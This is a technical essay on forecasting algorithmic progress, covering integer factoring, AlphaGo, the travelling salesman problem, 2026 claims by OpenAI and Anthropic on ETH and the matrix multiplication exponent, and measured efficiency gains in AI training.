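Most large numbers have no such pair of squares nearby. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik realised that the two squares need only differ by a multiple of the number. To factor 2041, he could subtract it from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51, which leaves 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400². When divided by 2041, the product of 46, 47, 49 and 51 leaves a remainder of 311, and 50,400 leaves 1416. The squares of these remainders must differ by a multiple of 2041. The remainders themselves differ by 1105, and the largest number that divides both 1105 and 2041 is 13,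 so 2041 is 13 × 157.

Choosing numbers whose product is a square can be done by solving simple equations instead of by another search. A number is a square if every prime appears an even number of times in its factorization. Only whether each count is odd or even matters, so each number can be written as a list of 0s and 1s, and Gaussian elimination finds a combination that adds up to all zeros modulo 2. The same arithmetic recovers a hidden parity function from examples. The method works only with numbers whose prime factors are all small, and these are rare. Pomerance's sieve finds them quickly because the values divisible by any given prime come at regular intervals, so a program can mark those values without testing each number.

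About 600 volunteers ran the sieve on more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days and collected 8.4 million relations. A parallel computer then did the elimination in 45 hours. The first three combinations gave nothing useful, and the fourth gave the two primes.

Atkins and colleagues put the sieve's total work at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work of a computer running a million instructions a second for a year. The smaller prime is about 3.5 × 10⁶³, so Pollard's method would have needed about 2.4 × 10³² multiplications. Atkins and colleagues rate Rivest's imaginary computer at roughly 3 million MIPS, so those multiplications would have taken about 2 × 10²² MIPS-years. If the sieve took 5,000 MIPS-years, it reduced the work by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸ compared with Pollard's method.

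To do 5,000 MIPS-years of work in 220 days, the volunteers' machines must have averaged about 8,300 MIPS. A large minicomputer of 1977 ran at about 1 MIPS, so machines contributed a factor of about 8,300, or nearly 4 powers of ten, while the algorithm contributed between 18 and 19. The continued-fraction method might be a fairer starting point, since it already existed. By Pomerance's formulas, the algorithmic gain over that method is around 2 × 10⁷, or a little over 7 powers of ten, which is still more than the gain from machines.

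Rivest had assumed a computer about 360 times as fast as all the volunteers' machines together. With the quadratic sieve, that computer might have factored RSA-129 in less than a day, so almost all of his error came from the choice of method.

The number field sieve soon overtook the quadratic sieve. In 1996, a team used it to factor a 130-digit number in about 15 percent of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken. Atkins and colleagues had estimated in 1994 that factoring a 512-bit number (155 digits) with their quadratic sieve program would take at least 500,000 MIPS-years, but warned that the number field sieve might do much better. Figures from RSA Laboratories (1999) imply about 13,000 MIPS-years, and the actual factorisation later that year took about 8,400. The 1994 estimate was still useful because it was explicitly about one algorithm.

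The record sizes show no sudden leap. Pomerance gives 20 digits in 1970, 50 in 1980 and 116 in 1990, and Grace describes a steady rise of about 5.5 digits a year. This is because the work increases steeply with length. Around the size of RSA-129, ten times as much computation lets the quadratic sieve factor numbers only about 13 digits longer. An improvement can therefore save an enormous number of operations but only modestly increase the length of number people can factor.

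### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so an exhaustive search would cover 250¹⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶⁰. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 turns, which gives around 10¹²³ sequences. No plausible growth in computing power would make either search feasible.

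Chess programs played well by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating who was winning from piece counts and other simple features. Nobody found a similarly simple way to estimate who was winning in Go. In 1997, shortly after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take about ten more years, though he said he disliked making predictions.

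AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver and colleagues described its design, which combined two neural networks with a search, in *Nature* that year.

The first, the policy network, learned from about 30 million positions in online games to predict strong players' moves. It matched the human player's move 57 percent of the time. During a game, it gave each legal move a probability, and the search concentrated on the likely ones, which reduced the breadth b. The second, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from a position without playing the game to the end, which reduced the depth d. If a program considers 5 moves at each turn and stops to evaluate after 10 turns, it examines 5¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 million. AlphaGo didn't use fixed cut-offs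 like these, but the effect was similar.

AlphaGo built its search tree one simulated line of play at a time. At each position, it favored moves that had led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network rated highly and the search had rarely tried. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. The search could still explore a move that the policy network rated poorly if the other moves led to poor results. Neither network guaranteed a correct evaluation, and AlphaGo lost a game to Lee after he played a move it had rated very unlikely. Full-board Go remains mathematically unsolved.

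AlphaGo also used a lot of hardware, but the hardware doesn't explain most of the gain. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs). Training took about four GPU-years: 50 GPUs ran for about three weeks to train the policy network, a day to improve it through self-play and another week to train the value network. A version on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs beat Crazy Stone in 77 percent of games even when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones. Silver and colleagues rated this version about 960 points above Crazy Stone. By Grace's estimate, doubling the computation of earlier programs added about 100 rating points, and less with each further doubling. To close the gap, those programs would have needed at least ten doublings, or a thousand times as much computation, and probably far more.

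The jump looks smaller when measured in years. Grace had found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, so a lead of four stones or more equals at least four years of progress at that rate. In 2013, Crazy Stone beat a professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone head start. Extending Grace's trend from that match would have predicted an even contest around 2017. A single match against a retired champion is a weak basis for a forecast, but the trend still came closer than most experts did. They had good reasons to think a new idea was necessary, but could not have known that it was nearly ready.

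### The travelling salesman

No one has found such a breakthrough for solving the travelling salesman problem exactly. Checking every route through 20 cities means comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the best routes through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20 cities.

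That greatly reduced the work, but each extra city still doubles it, and decades of further effort have produced no established method that lowers this factor of 2 for the general problem. With compute growing fourfold a year, the largest problem the method is guaranteed to solve grows by only about two cities a year. A compute-only forecast made in 1962 for the worst case would have held up very well. Under Sherry and Thompson's scoring, the whole improvement counts as zero, because a thousand-city problem was impossible before 1962 and remained so afterwards.

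People who needed actual routes did much better. George Dantzig and two colleagues solved a 49-city problem in 1954 with an early form of cutting planes, and later versions of that approach eventually solved the case with 85,900 stops. Li and colleagues report that this took 136 years of processor time and some analysis specific to that case. They also describe an approximate method, found by Nicos Christofides in 1976, that takes about n³ steps and never gives a route more than 1.5 times the shortest length. Nobody proved a better guarantee for the same general setting until 2020, and the proven improvement was about 10⁻³⁶.

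Approximation is far easier when distances are straight lines on a map. Li and colleagues note that researchers have reduced the growth in running time to linear, though with large constant factors. Approximate algorithms for the same practical problem have therefore improved greatly, while exact algorithms have barely improved since 1962, so a forecast has to specify which version of the problem it is about.

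### How often and how large

The surveys and the solver records seem to disagree. Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, while Grace found mostly smooth curves. This is partly because the smooth curves are averages. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* makes this point about mixed-integer programming, where the benchmark combined many problems of different difficulty. A new technique might turn one problem from impossible to trivial and leave the next unchanged, so the average rises gradually.

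A forecaster who cares about one specific problem should therefore expect long periods without improvement and a small yearly chance of an enormous one. The textbook sample suggests that this chance is about 1 percent for problems whose first algorithms take exponential time, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. A forecaster who cares about average performance on many tasks can put more weight on the trend. Cutting planes and AlphaGo are the two cases where the jump is easy to compare with earlier progress, and each was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate. Both come from a small, selected set of cases, so larger jumps are certainly possible.

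It isn't obvious whether AI forecasts should rely on the average improvement across many problems or on the record of single problems. The average is the better guide if advanced AI requires steady progress on hundreds of separate skills, but the record of single problems is more relevant if advanced AI depends on one missing capability, such as learning efficiently from little data.

The record also comes from tasks unlike those in machine learning. OpenAI notes in its work on efficiency that progress is easier to measure for a classic problem such as sorting than for machine learning, because sorting has a clearer measure of difficulty. Researchers can measure the compute needed to reach a fixed score in machine learning, but the score may not reflect the ability they care about. Machine learning also has no single problem size, n, to put into Sherry and Thompson's table. They suggest that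 algorithms matter more in fields with very large datasets, including machine learning, but they are extrapolating from problems with exact answers.

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude from their survey that many functions AI systems learn will probably lack guarantees, because neural networks produce approximate answers and only a minority of classic problems have good approximations with guarantees. This is a reasonable warning about reliability but weaker evidence about capability, since AlphaGo had no guarantee either, and people solve large travelling salesman problems every day with methods that could fail on a badly chosen case.

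AI researchers can also improve a system in ways that have no counterpart in the textbook record. In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) used examples from numerical analysis, operations research and computer science to study how new algorithms arise. They identified two promising channels for AI, which are generating or selecting better training data and finding alternatives to the transformer, the design behind current language models, that need less computation or learn more from each step. Textbook algorithms such as sorting do not learn from examples, so the surveys contain no base rate for gains from better training data.

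People did the research behind nearly all of these discoveries. Grace warned in 2013 that past rates may be a poor guide once AI systems do much of the work, because there could be far more researchers, better tools and much more money at stake. Those changes could raise the yearly chance of finding a better method where one exists, but they would not help with the half of textbook problems whose algorithms already have the best possible growth rate.

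## The 2026 claims on 3-SAT and matrix multiplication

In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published claims about two long-standing questions in the theory of algorithms, with proofs that AI models had found. The first question is how quickly a computer can solve 3-SAT. Both companies claim an algorithm faster than a widely used hypothesis allows. The second is how few operations it takes to multiply two large matrices. OpenAI claims a method whose number of operations grows more slowly with matrix size than that of any earlier method, and a proof that no method can improve on that growth rate. Independent researchers have reproduced the faster matrix method, but the other results rest on long new proofs and on formal versions that a computer can check.

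### What the exponential time hypothesis rules out

A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible true/false assignments. The best algorithms before 2026 took about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is 2 to the power 0.39n.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies that researchers can't keep lowering that 0.39 towards zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states ETH as the claim that, for some constant c greater than 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length. The same c must hold for every algorithm, so refuting ETH means showing that for every c greater than 0, however small, some algorithm needs only 2^(cn) steps, again ignoring polynomial factors.

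ETH doesn't specify c, so it would be a poor basis for a compute-only forecast even if it were true. If c were 0.001, an algorithm could solve a formula with 10,000 variables in about a thousand steps (2¹⁰), times the polynomial factor, without contradicting the hypothesis.

Researchers mainly used ETH to argue that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples. A 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses in total translates into a vertex cover problem (finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link) whose size is proportional to s. If ETH is true, vertex cover therefore takes exponential time. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, the translation produces about s² points, so ETH rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the number of points.

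Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his own papers might need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which cites an article in *WIRED*.

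### The October algorithms

OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company dates the proof to 16 October and its formal check to 17 October. Anthropic announced a very similar result a few hours after OpenAI, and Geekweek dates that result to 16 October as well.

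Both companies claim an algorithm that counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The fraction eventually falls below any c, which is enough to refute ETH, but it falls extremely slowly. The running time is also far from polynomial, so the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

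*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) explains how the algorithms first turn the formula into a network. Each variable and each clause becomes a node, and edges join each variable to the clauses that contain it. Every edge carries a 0 or a 1. A variable's node has the value 1 if all its edges carry the same bit, and a clause's node has the value 1 if the bits on its edges satisfy the clause. Otherwise, the node has the value 0.

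For each way of labelling the edges, the solver multiplies the values of all the nodes, then adds up the products. A satisfying assignment contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0, so the total is the number of satisfying assignments. For the formula (x or y) and (not x or y), the two assignments with y false each violate one clause and contribute 0, while the two with y true contribute 1 each, for a total of 2.

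This representation helps because the solver can sum over the variables in any order. To sum f(x, y) × g(y, z) over three bits, it could calculate all eight products, or it could take each value of y in turn, add f over both values of x, add g over both values of z, and multiply the two sums, which takes only two multiplications in total. On a long chain of variables, this reduces exponential work to linear work. Computer scientists call this calculation contraction. But when the formula's variables are densely connected, every order produces an enormous intermediate table.

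Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's algorithm gets around this. The algorithm rearranges the problem into K nodes, with a string of bits on the edge between every pair. Each node has its own copy of the strings on its edges, and an equality test on each edge requires the two copies to match. The algorithm then replaces the equality tests on a whole set of edges with an exact sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term has its own contraction order that takes little computation.

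For a single bit, one such sum is ½ + ½(−1)ˣ(−1)ʸ, which equals 1 when x and y are the same and 0 when they differ. In each term, x and y are in separate factors. This saves nothing on one bit, because two terms replace the bit's two possible values. The savings come from treating many edges together. With four nodes and N possible strings on each edge, every fixed order of contraction takes at least N⁴ steps, while Majdoddin gets about N^3.93 with one round of signed sums. The N^3.93 figure depends on recent preprints about matrix multiplication.

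The algorithm next merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes, K, that it can handle, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, 1/√2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. Cutting the exponent to a quarter therefore takes four more levels and raises the number of nodes to its 16th power. In general, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from an earlier step that splits formulas with many clauses into sparser ones.

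OpenAI's headline bound also comes from contracting a network. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026), the main text of OpenAI's paper develops a different method, based on interpolation, with a slightly worse exponent of n(log log n)²/√log n.

### Who has checked the 3-SAT proofs

Both companies say they verified their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version of OpenAI's result proves a slightly slower running time than the paper claims, but one that still refutes ETH. The paper's exact bound therefore has less support than the refutation. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors intended, including how it defines an algorithm and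 counts steps, but this is much easier than following the whole proof.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams told AFP that he had publicly doubted ETH for years, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The three wrote that their involvement should not count as certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. They signed no confidentiality agreement and receive no pay, Williams said in SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The group does not appear to have announced a conclusion by the start of December.

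Neither proof has yet had a published line-by-line review. Brunner and colleagues, several of them from MIT, nevertheless treat ETH as false and build on the result. Dias and Lima worked through the refutation's constants but still called it "claimed" in November. The refutation is probably correct, since it has two separately produced proofs, formal checks and no reported error after a month of close attention.

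### Crossover sizes

A method with a better growth rate needs less computation only above its crossover size. Reports put this size at more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables for Anthropic's version. According to Majdoddin's summary, Anthropic's paper gives a smaller number. Its bound in terms of the number of clauses, m, beats trying every assignment only when log m is above 8,000, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸ clauses if the logarithm is to base 2.

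The reported figure is closer to Majdoddin's own calculation. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, a sparse and favourable case, he finds a crossover at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ variables, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹², and mentions that another researcher, Tulsyan, separately calculated the same value. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, a number with about 660 billion digits, so "above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰" is true but far below his estimate.

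OpenAI's version has an even larger crossover on sparse formulas, where the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Dias and Lima find that the proof guarantees no gain over trying all 2ⁿ assignments unless such a formula has more than 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses combined. Nobody could write down a formula that long, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

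Better constants help little. Majdoddin lowers the sparse crossover for Anthropic's method to about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, or 10¹²⁶, and the general one to an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. He also argues that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's, however well tuned, can beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, because the exponent falls slowly as the network grows. An algorithm outside that class might avoid this obstacle, just as extended resolution avoids the limit on ordinary resolution, but nobody has found one. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Anthropic's Claude models and it is unreviewed, though its main conclusion agrees with the other calculations.

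### The fate of bounds that assumed ETH

Brunner and colleagues show that many of the bounds that depended on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. This rules out an exponent of L^0.99, for example. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n divided by a factor as small as √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99.

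For the travelling salesman on a map, ETH ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out n^0.49 and every smaller power, which is almost as strong. But it can't be used to distinguish bounds that differ only by logarithmic factors, so replacing some of the sharpest results requires a further assumption.

If the October claims hold, at least one bound is wrong. In cluster editing, the solver may add or remove at most k links to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time 2 to a power growing more slowly than k, times a polynomial in the size of the network. Other researchers then showed that this was impossible if ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) derives such an algorithm from any sufficiently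 fast method for 3-SAT. Besides the refutation of ETH, the speed-up required a new translation into 3-SAT, because the usual ones produced formulas that were too large.

Other problems still lack a suitable translation. Vertex cover can be solved in subexponential time if the October claims hold, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why the same does not obviously follow for several problems whose solution must form one connected piece. A natural way to express connectedness uses about n log n variables. Substituting this number into the new running time gives an exponent of at least n√log n, ignoring constants, which is slower than trying all 2ⁿ subsets of n points.

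Several related hypotheses were refuted within weeks of each other. Majdoddin points out that the refutation of ETH also disproves the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which concerns satisfying as many clauses as possible. Brunner and colleagues cite a November preprint by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir, *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*, which concerns finding k points that are all linked to each other. They also list weaker assumptions to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also refuted. A forecaster who relied on several of these conjectures would have been less protected than their number suggested, because one new technique can refute more than one of them.

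A conditional lower bound can therefore fail after 27 years of heavy use, perhaps with little warning. This failure changed growth rates but made no formula that people can write down easier to solve. A forecast about 3-SAT at practical sizes would still have held, but ETH would have given it little support, because ETH never specified how hard a formula of a given size must be.

### Multiplying matrices

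A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. For two n × n matrices, each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for two 2 × 2 matrices.

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of the answer is af + bh, which Strassen's method calculates as

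a(f − h) + (a + b)h.

This still takes two multiplications, but the first product can be reused in the bottom-right entry and the second in the top-left one. With enough reuse of this kind, all four entries can be computed from seven products.

The method also works when a, b and the rest are themselves matrices, so a solver can split a large matrix into four blocks, split those again and save one multiplication in eight at every level. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* calculates that ten levels of splitting reduce the product of two 1024 × 1024 matrices to 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the ordinary method. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.807 instead of n³.

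The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. Decades of increasingly complicated work lowered the best upper bound on ω to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result as an upper bound of 9/4, or 2.25, on the matrix multiplication exponent over the complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates OpenAI's preprint to 2 October and mentions an intermediate OpenAI bound just below 2.258 from late September. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* wrongly gives the October bound as 2.371177, which is barely different from the earlier record.

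The proof describes matrix multiplication as a tensor, a three-dimensional table that records which pairs of entries contribute to which part of the answer. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains how Strassen's later theory replaces the search for an algorithm with an optimisation problem. The theory uses functions called spectral points, each of which assigns a non-negative number to every tensor. If one calculation can be reduced to another, no spectral point gives the first a higher number than the second. Strassen also proved that, for large problems, an efficient reduction exists whenever no spectral point gives the first calculation a higher number than the second.

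As a result, ω is the base-2 logarithm of the largest value that any spectral point gives to 2 × 2 matrix multiplication. That logarithm is the sum of three numbers, one for each dimension of the multiplication. Each is at most 1, which gives the ordinary exponent of 3. OpenAI's proof connects matrix multiplication to polynomial multiplication, which takes few operations when a solver represents the polynomials by their values at chosen points. This connection restricts the three numbers further, so their sum is at most 9/4.

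An argument of this kind can prove that a fast method exists without constructing it. According to Maier, Rafael Pass has since given a separate constructive proof, and several other researchers have extended the bound from complex numbers to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Doğan and colleagues reach the same bound by a different method. These papers are recent preprints, but several people have derived the 9/4 upper bound in different ways, so it is the best supported of the autumn's claims.

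### The claimed limit at 9/4

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that 9/4 is also a lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. It states that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, even if additions are not counted. Maier notes that earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n².

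The proof works by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4. OpenAI's paper uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers released the same day argue that such networks must have at least a certain size. Enough rounds of compression would make them smaller than that, so the algorithm can't exist.

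The formal version covers most of the claim. Its Lean theorem states that ω equals 9/4 over every field, but it allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, so this gap matters little for ω. However, the exact figure of n^(9/4)/2 has not been formally checked with division allowed.

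Maier read the formal statement but did not run the proof, and by 30 November he knew of no independent run or public assessment by a specialist. OpenAI calls its collection "raw research data". In October it withdrew three other manuscripts because of a sign error, though none of the three had been formalised. The lower bound also deserves more caution than the upper bound because researchers have rarely proved strong limits on unrestricted computation.

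The table shows what the exponents imply for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

| Method or bound | Growth rate | Operations at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | n³ | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | n^2.807 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best upper bound by 2024 | n^2.371 | 3.0 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n^2.25 | 10⁹ |

Ignoring constant factors, the October result reduces the work threefold compared with the 2024 result and a thousandfold compared with the ordinary method. Constant factors could easily cancel both gains. If each step counted in the last row took a million operations, a figure invented for illustration, the new method would overtake the ordinary one only at n = 10⁸, where a single matrix has 10¹⁶ entries. Methods with the lowest exponents have generally been useless at practical sizes, and software still uses the ordinary method or occasionally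 Strassen's.

A proved lower bound would permanently remove some uncertainty about future algorithms, but only a small part of it at practical sizes. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, OpenAI's bound requires at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. The ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications, so the bound still allows a 2,000-fold saving. Bläser's older bound already limited the saving to about 4,000-fold. The gap between the two bounds grows with matrix size, and for matrices with a million rows the new one is about six times as strict.

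Less is settled about the Fourier transform. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that no method can improve on the fast Fourier transform's growth rate of n log n if it only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants of limited size. Researchers had proved no comparable limit for methods with unrestricted constants. A claim about the transform also appeared in 2026, and it would deserve as much confidence as the 9/4 upper bound only if other researchers could derive it independently.

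Neither the 3-SAT result nor the matrix results reduce the compute needed to train AI today. Training doesn't require solving astronomically large logical formulas, and the new bounds on matrix multiplication don't include a faster program for the chips used in training. The claimed lower bound doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for training, because it applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, while a network can use approximate arithmetic or matrices that are mostly zeros. The bound also limits only a single multiplication, so a better learning algorithm could reach the same capability with fewer multiplications of the same size.

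## Measurements of algorithmic progress in AI training

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. The factor A(t) in the forecast inequality represents these gains, and published estimates of its growth range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because data are limited and partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

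### Fitting a trend to many models

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers call its average prediction error the loss. The loss falls as developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), N, and tokens of training text, D. A standard formula for this is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to data.

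*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a version of this formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It represented algorithmic progress by multiplying each model's parameter count and amount of training data by factors that grow at a constant yearly rate. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, who worked on the paper, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly reduction, based on updated data.

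The fit assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the formula can't be used to separate the effects of compute and algorithms on the loss. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, and calls it potentially devastating.

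Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so b should be the same for all of them. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

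That figure depends heavily on k. If compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The estimate is about 4 times a year using the Llama 2 family and about 20 using Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Each family has only four models.

A third estimate uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that

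growth of horizon = e × (growth of compute + growth of algorithms),

with growth measured in natural logarithms. From two model families they put e at about 0.454. Horizons doubled about every seven months, a growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, and fourfold growth in compute accounts for 1.39 of that. The remaining 1.23 corresponds to algorithms improving 3.4 times a year. With more precise inputs, Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 37. In this method, as in the others, algorithmic progress is whatever compute fails to explain, so an error in e goes straight into the result.

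### Comparing models of equal capability

A more direct method is to compare the compute used by models that perform equally well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image recognition and found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the chosen level of performance. An old method can reach an easy level with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem unimportant, but it might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem responsible for almost all of the progress.

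The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an AI safety research organisation. It defines a series of capability levels by average score on ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the required compute falls by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average of the lines implies a factor of 57.

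Some of the individual estimates are hard to trust. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a yearly improvement of about 2 times at one capability level and 30,000 times at the level just below it. The slower estimate uses two models released five weeks apart. Epoch AI shows how such short gaps can produce absurd rates by comparing xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

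A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a lot of compute for their performance, had inflated the estimate. Without them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. There are still other objections. Developers may tune later models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute each time they are run, which training compute doesn't include. The post's overall guess for the coming year is 20 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

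The post also states that it measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. They often do this by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Nobody could have trained DistilBERT this way before the teacher existed, so fast catch-up doesn't show that the first model to reach a new capability could have used equally little compute.

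| Estimate | What the compared models have in common | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, before any later fine-tuning | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Benchmark score an earlier model had reached | 16× or 57× | 2–30,000× between score levels |

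The ranges are not directly comparable, because the first two are 95 percent intervals and the others show how much results differ between model families or score levels. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is an improvement of about 10 times a year for all training, including the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first stage, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. All four methods give estimates of several times a year, but none can distinguish 3 from 10 with much confidence.

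### Compute-equivalent gain

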